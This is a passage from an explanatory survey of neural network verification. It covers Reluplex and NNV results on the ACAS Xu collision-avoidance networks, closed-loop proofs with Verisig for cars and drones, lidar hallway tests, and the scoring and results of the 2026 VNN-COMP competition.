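In exact mode, each ReLU whose input can take either sign can double the number of stars, just as it can double the number of cases in Marabou's search. In over-approximate mode there is always one star, and each ReLU adds at most one coefficient and three constraints.

Better programming can't remove the worst case, because ReLU networks can encode very hard logic puzzles. Katz and colleagues proved this with a problem called 3-SAT. It consists of a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three true-or-false statements to be true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

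1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

then equals 1 if at least one of the three statements is true and 0 if none is. A network built from such pieces can represent the whole list, and a verifier that decides whether all the outputs can be 1 has solved the puzzle. Verification is therefore NP-complete. A verifier that was efficient on every ReLU network would also give an efficient method for thousands of other hard problems, and nobody has found one.

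Real networks usually need far fewer stars than the worst case, which is 2^300 for 300 ReLUs. In the NNV paper, Tran and colleagues analyzed 45 networks of that size for one property, and each produced between 88 and 70,631 stars. The input set was small, so most ReLUs kept the same sign throughout it and needed no cut.

The number of ReLUs is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Tran and colleagues also tested networks that recognize handwritten digits, which have 784 inputs, one for each pixel. They looked for the largest change to every pixel that provably leaves the answer the same. For a network with 140 neurons, exact mode proved a change of 0.0058 before the computer ran out of memory, and over-approximate mode proved 0.0048. If black is 0 and white is 1, a change of 0.0058 is about one and a half of 255 shades of gray. Exact mode ran out of time on all four larger networks, which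 had between 250 and 4,000 neurons.

Over-approximation makes it possible to analyze much larger networks. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) adapts star sets to images. Tran and colleagues report that NNV can use this method to analyze VGG16 and VGG19, two image classifiers with more than 100 million weights. The analysis covers small changes to particular images, so it does not show that either network classifies images correctly in general.

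### The collision-avoidance networks

The main test case for these tools was an early prototype of 45 neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system. The networks approximate a large table of scores for possible maneuvers. They take up less than three megabytes in total, according to Katz and colleagues, while the table was too large for the computers on many aircraft. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) that the networks performed as well as the table in simulation. However, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still describes the system's logic as a set of large tables, with networks as one way to compress them.

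The system uses seven pieces of information. Five are inputs to each network: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two are the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. The developers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine times. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLUs and scores five options: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn of 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the option with the lowest score.

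Engineers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argued that this could not rule out errors between the tested points, and wrote down ten properties to prove. The table gives Reluplex's total running time for each.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 109.6 |
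| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23.0 |
| 3. Intruder directly ahead and approaching: not clear of conflict | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder directly ahead, slower, moving away: not clear of conflict | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 50.1 |
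| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | violated | 11.1 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 27.7 |
| 10. Intruder far away, on a different network: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

In total, Reluplex checked 171 combinations of property and network. It proved the property in 130 cases, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on five. The proofs and counterexamples took about ten days of computing.

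Katz and colleagues also proved that small changes to certain inputs do not change the advisory. They tested five arbitrary inputs to one network with five sizes of change. The hardest of these proofs took about four hours. They could prove such stability for all inputs at once only on small networks.

### How much faster NNV was

In the NNV paper, Tran and colleagues ran several tools on properties 3 and 4, this time on all 45 networks. They used a desktop computer and allowed the tools four processor cores. They tested the original version of Marabou.

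| Tool | Property 3, seconds | Property 4, seconds | Proved (property 3 / property 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 28,454 | 11,880 | 42 / 42 |
| Marabou | 19,466 | 8,470 | 42 / 42 |
| Marabou, dividing the inputs | 111,880 | 25,110 | 42 / 42 |
| ReluVal | 416 | 27 | 42 / 42 |
| NNV, exact | 1,371 | 470 | 42 / 42 |
| NNV, over-approximate | 52 | 19 | 29 / 32 |

Both properties are false for the same three networks, so each can be proved for at most 42. NNV's over-approximate mode was hundreds of times faster than Reluplex, but it failed to prove 13 true cases for property 3 and ten for property 4. Its exact mode proved every true case and was more than 20 times faster than Reluplex. ReluVal, a tool from Columbia University that tracks intervals as formulas and divides the input range, was about three times as fast as the exact mode on property 3 and 17 times as fast on property 4.

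NNV's speed advantage over Reluplex also depended on hardware. In their paper on star sets, Tran and colleagues report that NNV's exact mode was on average about 19 times faster than Reluplex, a figure that *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) repeats. NNV used 90 cores in that comparison, while Reluplex can use only one. On one network, exact mode took 790 seconds with a single core, compared with 653 for Reluplex, and 80 seconds with ten cores. Star sets have the benefit of being easy to process in parallel, but much of the reported speedup came from the additional cores.

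Running times from different papers are hard to compare. For the same network and property, Reluplex took 653 seconds in the star-set paper and 83 seconds in the NNV paper. The later paper's version of NNV also solved fewer linear programs, because it used a faster method to estimate many ranges. Later competitions ran the tools on common hardware and tested them on many more kinds of network.

### What the proofs cover

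A proof of property 3 covers every combination of inputs in one region of the input space, including those that no simulation had tried. In this region, the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost directly toward the aircraft, and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more. The region is about one part in 40 million of the full range of all five inputs. Property 7, which covers the full range, is the one that Reluplex could neither prove nor refute.

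Someone also has to choose the right property. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The violations of properties 3 and 4 by three networks are probably not errors either. These networks are used when the last advisory was clear of conflict and the aircraft will remain safely separated in height for at least another minute, so there may be no need to turn. Katz and colleagues had left these three out of their own tests.

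Checking Property 8 exposed a real error, an input for which the network disagreed with the original table. Katz and colleagues said that retraining would correct it. Retraining would also require rerunning every earlier proof about that network. Even a network that matched the table perfectly would share any safety flaws in the table.

The proofs also assume that the five inputs are accurate. If a sensor puts the intruder 1,700 feet away when it is 1,200 feet away, the theorem still holds for the network's output, but the advisory is for the wrong situation. The proofs do not cover the software that chooses among the 45 networks, for example when the remaining time is seven seconds and the nearest networks are for five and ten. They also assume exact arithmetic, but the aircraft's computer rounds its results.

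Above all, the proofs concern one advisory at one moment. In the situation that property 3 describes, the two aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. Even if one of them began a strong turn immediately, it would move only about 22 feet to the side in that time. The network's advisory, though provably right, comes too late to make much difference. Whether the system prevents collisions depends on its earlier advisories and on how the aircraft moved in response.

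## Proving that a network steers a vehicle safely

To prove that a controller prevents collisions, a tool has to analyze the network and the vehicle together. Closed-loop verification does this in cycles, as in the taxiing example. In each cycle, the tool starts with a set of possible states, computes the network's possible commands, and then computes the next set of states. It also has to check the vehicle's motion between commands.

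### How errors build up

Suppose a vehicle is x meters to the right of a line, and once per cycle a network moves it u meters sideways. The network has one neuron, which uses the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1:

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),  u = 1 − 2σ(x)

A vehicle one meter to the right of the line gets the command −0.46 and ends up 0.54 meters from it. If the vehicle starts anywhere within a meter of the line, every cycle brings it closer.

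A crude tool might keep only the range of each quantity. If x lies between −1 and 1 and u between −0.46 and 0.46, it computes that the new position x + u lies between −1.46 and 1.46. The tool does not track how u depends on x, so this range includes the case where a vehicle on the far right receives the command meant for one on the far left.

| After cycle | True range (m) | Range from the crude tool (m) |
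|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.54 | ±1.46 |
| 2 | ±0.28 | ±2.09 |
| 3 | ±0.14 | ±2.86 |

After three cycles the computed range is about 20 times too wide, and it keeps growing while the real vehicle settles on the line.

Practical tools are less crude, but they can lose the same information when they pass a set from the network to the plant. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe point out in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* that precise methods exist for the network and the plant separately, but that these methods store sets in different forms. Each conversion between forms discards some of the dependencies, and the accumulated error "quickly renders the result useless".

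### How Verisig turns a network into differential equations

Verisig avoids the conversion by rewriting the network in a form that tools for vehicle motion already accept. One such tool, Flow*, analyzes hybrid systems, which have several modes. In each mode, the variables follow a set of differential equations, and they can jump to new values when the system switches modes. In a heated room, for example, the temperature follows one equation when the heater is on and another when it is off.

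The rewriting relies on a property of the sigmoid. Since 1 − σ(x) equals e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x)), differentiating the formula above gives

σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x))

This is a differential equation, but it describes change as the input x varies, and a hybrid system changes over time. Ivanov and colleagues therefore introduced an artificial time t that runs from 0 to 1, and defined g(t) = σ(tx). By the chain rule,

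dg/dt = x g(1 − g),  with g(0) = 0.5 and g(1) = σ(x)

For x = 2, g starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.88, which is the neuron's output. If x can be any value between 1 and 2, Flow* follows all the possible curves at once and computes that g ends between 0.73 and 0.88, apart from any approximation error.

Each layer of the network becomes one mode, in which all the neurons in the layer evolve together. At t = 1 the system jumps to the next mode. The jump multiplies the outputs by the next layer's weights, sets every g back to 0.5 and restarts the artificial clock. A layer of N neurons needs 2N variables, a g and an input for each neuron. Physical time does not advance while the system passes through the network. After the last layer, the system enters the plant's mode with the new command, and the vehicle moves until the network runs again.

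The rewriting is exact, so the only approximation comes from Flow* when it computes the reachable sets. The method also works for the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1. Verisig does not accept ReLU networks, so it could not analyze the collision-avoidance networks on which researchers had tested Reluplex and NNV.

### A car in a valley and a quadrotor

Ivanov and colleagues first tested Verisig on mountain car, a standard exercise for controllers that learn by trial and error. A weak car starts in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right. It cannot climb the hill directly, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The model has two state variables, position p and velocity v, and the network sets the engine command u at each step:

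new p = p + v
new v = v + 0.0015u − 0.0025 cos(3p)

The network had two hidden layers of 16 neurons. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, and each step subtracts 0.1u². The usual standard for solving the task is an average of at least 90 points over 100 random starts. Ivanov and colleagues tried to prove a stronger property, that the car scores at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4.

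They divided this range into 13 pieces because the network behaves very differently at the two ends, and the reachable sets grow too large when one calculation covers both. Verisig proved the property for 12 pieces, or 95 percent of the range. The proofs took 8 to 24 minutes each and about three hours in total. Verisig could not prove the property for the last piece, from −0.6 to −0.59, because it is false there. A simulated run starting at −0.6 scored only 88. The researchers suggested retraining the network with more runs that start from that end.

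The second test used a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that had to follow a planned path around obstacles. Six state variables gave its position and velocity relative to the plan. A network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons chose among eight combinations of pitch, roll and thrust. Verisig proved that the drone stays within 0.32 meters of the plan for 30 steps, so it misses the obstacles. The proof covers all starting points in a square 10 centimeters wide, with every other variable starting at zero.

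The quadrotor proof took 16 calculations of 11 to 59 minutes each, seven and a half hours in total. The quadrotor was harder to verify than the car mainly because its network picks from a list of actions. When the set of possible states is wide enough that the network could choose either of two actions, Verisig has to follow both, and the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

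### Taylor models

Flow* represents sets by Taylor models. A Taylor model describes a function by a polynomial p and an interval I that bounds the error, so that f(x) always lies in p(x) + I for x in a given range. For the sigmoid between −1 and 1, a simple Taylor model is

σ(x) = 0.5 + x/4 + e,  where e is between −0.019 and 0.019

In the example with the line, the command becomes u = −x/2 − 2e and the new position is x/2 − 2e, which gives the true range of −0.54 to 0.54. The crude tool was wrong because it treated the position and the command as unrelated. A Taylor model keeps both as formulas in the same x, so most of the position cancels when the two are added. After the second cycle the position is x/4 plus an error of at most 0.025, where x is still the vehicle's starting position.

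The error interval, also called the remainder, is the weak point. When a tool multiplies two Taylor models, it multiplies the polynomials exactly, but the new remainder is

range(p₁)·I₂ + range(p₂)·I₁ + I₁·I₂

The tool computes this with plain intervals, which ignore dependencies between variables. If the remainder becomes a large part of the set, a Taylor model is hardly better than plain intervals.

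The original Verisig used Taylor models only indirectly, when Flow* traced each neuron through artificial time. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2021) removed that step in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. Their program bounds each neuron's input, expands the sigmoid as a polynomial around the middle of that range, and uses Taylor's theorem to bound the error. This made most proofs about ten times faster. A typical piece of the mountain car problem took half a minute instead of more than ten minutes, and a piece of a cruise control problem took about 25 minutes instead of more than nine hours. The quadrotor proof sped up less because most of its computation was for the plant.

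### What Verisig 2.0 changed

The same year, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues presented a second new version in *Verisig 2.0*, designed to slow the growth of the remainder. Much of that growth comes from the wrapping effect, which arises when a tool encloses a tilted shape in an upright box. For example, a thin strip along the diagonal of a square has almost no area, but the smallest upright box around it is the whole square.

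Verisig 2.0 uses two techniques from earlier work on differential equations. The first, preconditioning, rotates the coordinates at each layer so that the box lines up with the strip. The program takes the rotation from the linear terms of the polynomials, which usually account for most of the set's shape. The second, shrink wrapping, replaces the set with a slightly larger one that polynomials alone can describe when the remainder exceeds 1 percent of the set's total range. This adds some error immediately, but later cycles can track the whole set as formulas again. Verisig 2.0 can also compute the neurons of a layer in parallel.

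The comparison with the 2021 Taylor-model version covered 17 combinations of plant and network. Verisig 2.0 proved the required property in 16, and the earlier version in 11. The table gives running times in seconds for five of the cases, with each time measured on a single small piece of the starting region.

| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Earlier Verisig | Verisig 2.0, one core | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores |
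|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | 2 × 16 | 33 | 52 | 48 |
| Mountain car, larger network | 2 | 2 × 200 | not proved | 4,311 | 1,241 |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 2 × 20 | 703 | 697 | 636 |
| Cruise control | 6 | 3 × 20 | not proved | 1,512 | 529 |
| Racing car | 4 | 2 × 64 | 52,021 | 3,654 | 3,411 |

The new techniques helped most where the network was large or had many inputs. They made little difference in verifying the quadrotor and slowed verification of the smallest problem. The earlier version had proved that the cruise control system keeps a safe distance, but the goal in this comparison was to prove a narrower result, that the car ends up within a small target region.

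Verisig 2.0 credits the same DARPA contract as the original, along with the Army Research Office and a new ONR award. The plants in its tests had at most six state variables, whereas Neema's targets were 20 dimensions for the program's first phase and 100 for the last. Ivanov and colleagues wrote that researchers had mostly tested such methods on systems with several state variables and at most 41 measurements. In 2021, published closed-loop proofs were therefore far from Neema's targets, unless one also counts the variables that represent neurons.

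### NNV and the cruise control study

NNV handles the network and the plant with separate methods. It computes the network's possible commands with star sets. If the equations of motion are linear, NNV uses star sets for the plant too, and the same coefficients describe both the vehicle's state and the command, which preserves the relationship between them. For nonlinear equations, NNV passes the commands to CORA, which uses zonotopes. A zonotope is like a star set whose coefficients vary independently between −1 and 1. Zonotopes are quick to compute with, but they can't represent every shape a star set can.

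Even with a linear plant, the exact method becomes slow, because the network splits the star sets in one cycle and may split each of the resulting sets again in the next. The over-approximate method instead draws one box around all the sets after each cycle, which keeps the calculation short but loses some of the dependencies.

Tran and colleagues tested NNV on an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a car at a safe distance behind another. The model's six state variables are the position, speed and acceleration of each car. A ReLU network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the following car and updates its command every tenth of a second. The following car starts at 30 to 30.5 meters per second, about 60 meters behind the lead car, which suddenly brakes hard. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 meters plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds,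 a total of about 52 meters at the initial speed.

With a linear plant, NNV proved the system safe when the lead car's initial speed was between 27 and 30 meters per second, and found it unsafe between 24 and 27. It checked these speeds in six ranges of 1 meter per second, each of which took between 9 and 20 seconds. Tran and colleagues then made the plant nonlinear by adding a small friction term that depends on the square of the speed. NNV now found the system unsafe in all six ranges, and each calculation took about five to six minutes.

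Tran and colleagues called this surprising. Loose sets alone would not explain it, because in this mode NNV reports a system as unsafe only after simulating a run that breaks the requirement. The friction is also tiny. At 30 meters per second, it slows a car by about 0.045 meters per second squared, which shifts its position by roughly half a meter in five seconds. If friction is the whole explanation, the cases that NNV had proved safe must have had very little margin. They noted that they had trained the network on the linear model, and warned that controllers trained in simulation may fail in real systems because simulations never match those systems exactly.

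Verisig's developers compared the two tools on a different cruise control network and a gentler braking maneuver. They adjusted the settings to make the running times similar, but Verisig still took 50 to 100 percent longer. By the end of the five seconds, NNV's reachable sets were two to three times larger than Verisig's. Ivanov and colleagues attributed the difference to NNV's switching between two kinds of set, while Verisig treats the network and plant as one system. In the later tests of Verisig 2.0, NNV proved none of the 13 cases it could attempt. But all of those networks used sigmoid or tanh neurons, and star sets work best with ReLU.

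### A racing car that finds its way by lidar

In all of these problems, the network receives a few exact numbers, such as position and speed. Networks are more useful when they can take raw sensor data. To see how well Verisig could verify such networks, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) used the F1/10, a small autonomous racing car, in *Case Study*. A network steered the car using lidar, which measures distances with laser beams.

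The car had to drive down a hallway, make a right-angle turn and continue to about the middle of the next hallway, all within seven seconds. Two state variables described the car's position, one its speed and one its heading. The researchers kept the throttle constant, which limited the speed to about 2.4 meters per second, and the network chose a steering angle ten times per second. They wanted to prove that the car would never come within 0.3 meters of a wall from any starting point on a line 20 centimeters wide in the middle of the first hallway.

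The proof also needed a model of the sensor. If a wall is d meters away and a ray meets it at an angle φ from the perpendicular, the lidar should measure d/cos φ. In the turn, a ray could reach any of four walls. When the set of possible car positions is wide enough for one ray to hit either of two walls, Verisig has to follow both cases. Rays nearly parallel to a wall are also a problem, because a tiny change in heading greatly changes the measured distance.

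A full scan has 1,081 rays, but the researchers used only 21, 41 or 61. They trained 12 controllers that used 21 rays by trial and error in simulation, half with the DDPG algorithm and half with the newer TD3. Each controller had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons. Verisig completed the proof for seven of the 12. For the other five, it either crashed or could not finish even the smallest pieces within ten hours.

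Of the four controllers with more rays, Verisig handled only one, which had 41 rays and 64 neurons per layer. Two of the 100 pieces in that proof did not finish within 24 hours, so the proof is incomplete. The other 98 took more than three hours each on average, which helps explain why verifying a full scan was not feasible. With 21 rays, the averages ranged from about one to two and a half hours per piece, and each proof needed 40 to 100 pieces.

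The network accounted for only about 10 percent of the running time. Most of the time went into analyzing the car, especially its lidar. A faster verifier for networks alone, such as those in the previous section, would therefore have saved little time.

### The car in a real hallway

The researchers then tested all 12 of the 21-ray controllers on the physical car. Each controller drove ten times in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model, with most of the reflective surfaces covered, and ten times with them uncovered. The researchers counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is an easier standard than the proof's requirement that the car stay 0.3 meters from the walls.

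| Training algorithm | Proof | Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | completed | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG | not completed | 4 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3 | completed | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3 | not completed | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The two DDPG controllers with complete proofs crashed in 18 of 20 runs in the unmodified hallway. Ivanov and colleagues attributed the crashes to lidar faults. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the sensor receives no return and registers no obstacle, so the network may steer toward a wall that is partly missing from its input. Such faults also caused crashes with the covers in place.

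To check this explanation, the researchers removed five rays near the turn in simulation. One of the two DDPG controllers with a proof was then safe in 24 percent of the simulated runs, while two TD3 controllers were safe in 75 and 83 percent, a pattern similar to the one in the hallway. The researchers also tried to train a controller to cope with missing rays, but neither algorithm produced one.

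With the surfaces covered, controllers with proofs were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91 percent), and controllers without proofs in 45 of 50 (90 percent). These results support a weaker claim than the conclusion by Ivanov and colleagues that verification is "strongly correlated with safe performance" when the environment resembles the model. The lidar model was evidently fairly accurate in that hallway, but controllers with proofs were hardly safer than those without. A controller without a proof can still be safe, since a proof is often missing only because the calculation became too large.

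In the unmodified hallway, the training algorithm mattered much more than the proof. The amount of work a proof required may have been more informative than whether Verisig completed it. Both DDPG controllers with proofs required pieces of 2 millimeters, while 5-millimeter pieces were enough for all five TD3 controllers. Ivanov and colleagues saw the need for small pieces as a sign that a network reacts strongly to small changes in its input. With so few controllers, though, the difference in piece size could simply reflect the difference between the two algorithms.

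### Whether a proof about a model is worth having

A closed-loop proof is only as reliable as its models of the plant and the sensors. A small friction term reversed the result in the cruise control study, and shiny surfaces did the same in the hallway. The researchers on both projects acknowledged the problem, and the Pennsylvania group designed the hallway tests to measure it. They argue that the errors can be studied and added to the model. For example, they checked that ignoring the car's sideways slip made no significant difference to the model's predictions at low speed. A later proof could also include the missing rays from their simulations, if someone can train a network that handles them.

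A proof also helps to locate the cause of a failure. If the calculation is correct and the vehicle still hits a wall, the model must have been wrong about something, such as the lidar, the equations of motion or the starting position. Without a proof, the network could also be at fault. But this helps only after the crash, unless a monitor checks the model's assumptions while the vehicle is running.

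Writing down a precise model can expose errors before anyone drives. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) studied a highway car with a neural network controller, using a theorem prover, which derives safety from logical rules instead of computing one set of possible states after another. Their proof that the car avoids collisions has no time limit, whereas the cruise control and racing car proofs cover five and seven seconds. It allows the reaction time and braking force to vary, but it considers only a single lane with cars ahead or behind. They also discovered that the written specification and the simulator disagreed. They tried to correct the mismatches and found many counterexamples that pointed to problems in the training environment.

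Even with a perfect plant model, engineers would still have to decide what to prove. In *Case Study* the property was distance from the walls, which does not account for a person in the hallway. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that proofs about a learned model provide practical assurance only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the whole system and to assumptions about its environment. Taylor Johnson, one of NNV's developers, is a coauthor.

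### Results from 2026

Researchers have kept looking for ways to analyze the network and the plant together. By 2023, Verisig 2.0 had strong competition. *POLAR-Express* (2023), which also relies on Taylor models, reported faster proofs and tighter sets than six other tools. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) combines Taylor models for the plant with CROWN, a fast method of bounding a network's outputs. CROWN is also the basis of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2023 competition for verifying single networks. A tutorial, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), shows how to apply that tool's bounding software to closed loops by treating one full cycle of network and plant as a single function, bounding its result and repeating.

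*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) adds a calculation that runs backward from the goal to find states from which the controller is certain to reach it. If the set produced by the forward calculation lies entirely among those states, the tool can stop early. This could reduce the number of cycles over which error accumulates. The shortcut is sound only if the backward set is an under-approximation, which may omit some states from which the controller is certain to reach the goal but must not include any others.

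In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) at Stanford join the two halves more closely by unrolling all the cycles into one large graph, with a copy of the network and of the plant's equations for each time step. Their program encloses the nonlinear motion between linear upper and lower bounds, the same form that fast network verifiers use, so one calculation can run through the whole graph. If the resulting bounds are too loose, the program either splits a neuron into cases, as Marabou does, or divides the range of a state variable and bounds the motion more tightly in each part. The calculations run in parallel on graphics processors.

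Barrett also helped develop Reluplex, and in 2017 its developers left the closed-loop question for later work. Nine years later, Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over the best existing tools but still call scalability "the central obstacle". They say the leading tools cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion of real autonomous systems.

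## What the tool competitions measure

Most of the comparisons described so far come from papers by the developers of one of the tools, who chose the test problems and settings. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, is a more controlled test. It mostly covers open-loop verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, in which 11 teams entered 13 tools.

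### How the scoring works

The competition tests tools on instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool can report that the property holds, supply a counterexample, or give no answer. Related instances form a benchmark. One benchmark, for example, has 186 instances that use the collision-avoidance networks from the Reluplex paper, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Teams see the benchmarks in advance and can tune their tools for them. The organizers then run all the tools on rented cloud computers. Each team picks one of three equally priced types, two of which have a graphics processor.

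A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, nothing for no answer, and loses 150 for a wrong one. One mistake cancels 15 correct answers, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 15 times in 16. Tools get no bonus for finishing before the time limit. The organizers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 and a tool with a negative total gets zero. The regular track consists of benchmarks that at least half the teams voted for. It had 24 in 2026, so a perfect score was 2,400.

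The penalty for incorrect answers can change a tool's ranking. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 instances in a sentence classification benchmark, but the organizers marked 86 of its other answers as incorrect, so it scored zero on that benchmark. Without those penalties, it would have finished third overall, about one point ahead of PyRAT.

As in 2023, the organizers credit AFOSR grants and DARPA, but the DARPA contract is now under ANSR, the successor to Assured Autonomy. The companies Safe Intelligence and MathWorks paid for the computing. MathWorks makes MATLAB, the software in which Vanderbilt wrote NNV.

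### The 2026 results

The regular track contained 3,373 instances.

| Place | Tool | Score | Instances solved | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
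| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

Some of the incorrect results are faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs. Agate's developer, for example, says the tool's poor result was partly due to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

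α,β-CROWN, which also won in 2023, computes linear bounds on a network's outputs, much like the triangle relaxation described earlier. It adjusts the slopes of those bounds to make them tighter and splits the problem into cases when they are still too loose. A graphics processor can bound many cases at once. The developers of α,β-CROWN proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, which might have favored their tool, but it also scored 100 on all 17 of the others.

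These methods have made the original test case easy. Three tools solved all 186 collision-avoidance instances. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45, which appear to be property 1 on each of the 45 networks. In 2017 Reluplex needed days to check that property on the 45 networks and left four instances unfinished.

Marabou, which came second in 2023, did not take part in 2026, so the ranking can't be used to compare it with the current leaders. Haoze Wu, the first author of the Marabou 2.0 paper, was still one of the organizers. Marabou's developers had also contributed a benchmark on distorted images of digits, and six tools solved all 72 of its instances.

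NNV competed in 2020 and 2021 and has entered every round since 2023. It rose from sixth of seven tools in 2023 to fifth of 13 in 2026, but its 2026 score was less than half of α,β-CROWN's. Some of the tools ranked below it were weak. SuperSimple, for example, is a deliberately minimal program that tries an attack and then a standard bounding method, though it still solved 46 percent of the instances.

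NNV did well on small networks, solving 95 percent of the collision-avoidance instances. It solved no instances in five other benchmarks, including one based on VGG16, a large image classifier that NNV's developers had applied the tool to in 2020. Four other tools each solved at least 15 of the 18 VGG16 instances.

### When an answer counts as correct

For most instances, nobody knows the right answer beforehand. If two tools disagree, the organizers check the counterexample. If it is valid, the tool that reported a proof loses 150 points. But if no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof earns 10 points, the same as a true one.

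SobolBox samples a network's outputs, looks for extreme values, and can report that a property holds when it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that such results are unsound. SobolBox still scored 100 on a benchmark about steering a taxiing aircraft, where it reported 59 properties as true and found one counterexample. These answers were probably right, since nine tools gave the same ones, but SobolBox had not proved that the 59 properties held.

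Results on a benchmark of vision transformers, a newer kind of image classifier, are harder to judge. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, and α,β-CROWN for 123. The benchmark's designers had removed instances for which a standard attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining ones may not expose unsound tools. ACT may be right about all 200, but the competition gives little evidence either way.

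Two benchmarks address this problem. One encodes logic puzzles whose answers the designers know. The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that the α,β-CROWN team made hard to find. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect result in the regular track came on SoundnessBench. In the longer term, the organizers want tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check, as Marabou 2.0 can already do for some networks.

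### The rounding problem

Checking a counterexample means running the network on it and looking at the output. Because computers round numbers, that output can depend on the order of the calculation. In 32-bit arithmetic, which neural networks commonly use, 1 + 100,000,000 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 1. A verifier and a reference program can therefore compute slightly different outputs for the same network and input.

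Earlier rounds dealt with this by allowing a small tolerance, but then one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it could both be accepted. In the earlier worked example, the network's output y never exceeds 0.5, so if a counterexample must reach 0.50005, none exists. With a tolerance of 0.0001, however, the input x = 0.5 passes as a counterexample because its output of 0.5 is close enough.

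In 2026 the organizers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly and computed the output with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output also meets the conditions exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of meeting them, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its 10 points, but no other tool loses any. Contradictory answers can therefore both earn points. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise, since the reference program rounds its results too.

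Rounding also weakens proofs that assume exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing network verifiers cannot rule out faults in the software itself. It introduces 912 test problems written in C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and uses them to evaluate eight general-purpose software verifiers. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding on an ordinary processor but not on a graphics processor.

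### A verifier written by an AI agent

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the runner-up, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software made by telling an AI what you want instead of writing the code yourself. Vibecheck combines several known methods, including star sets and the adjustable bounds of α,β-CROWN, with a search procedure for graphics processors that its developers describe as "maybe new".

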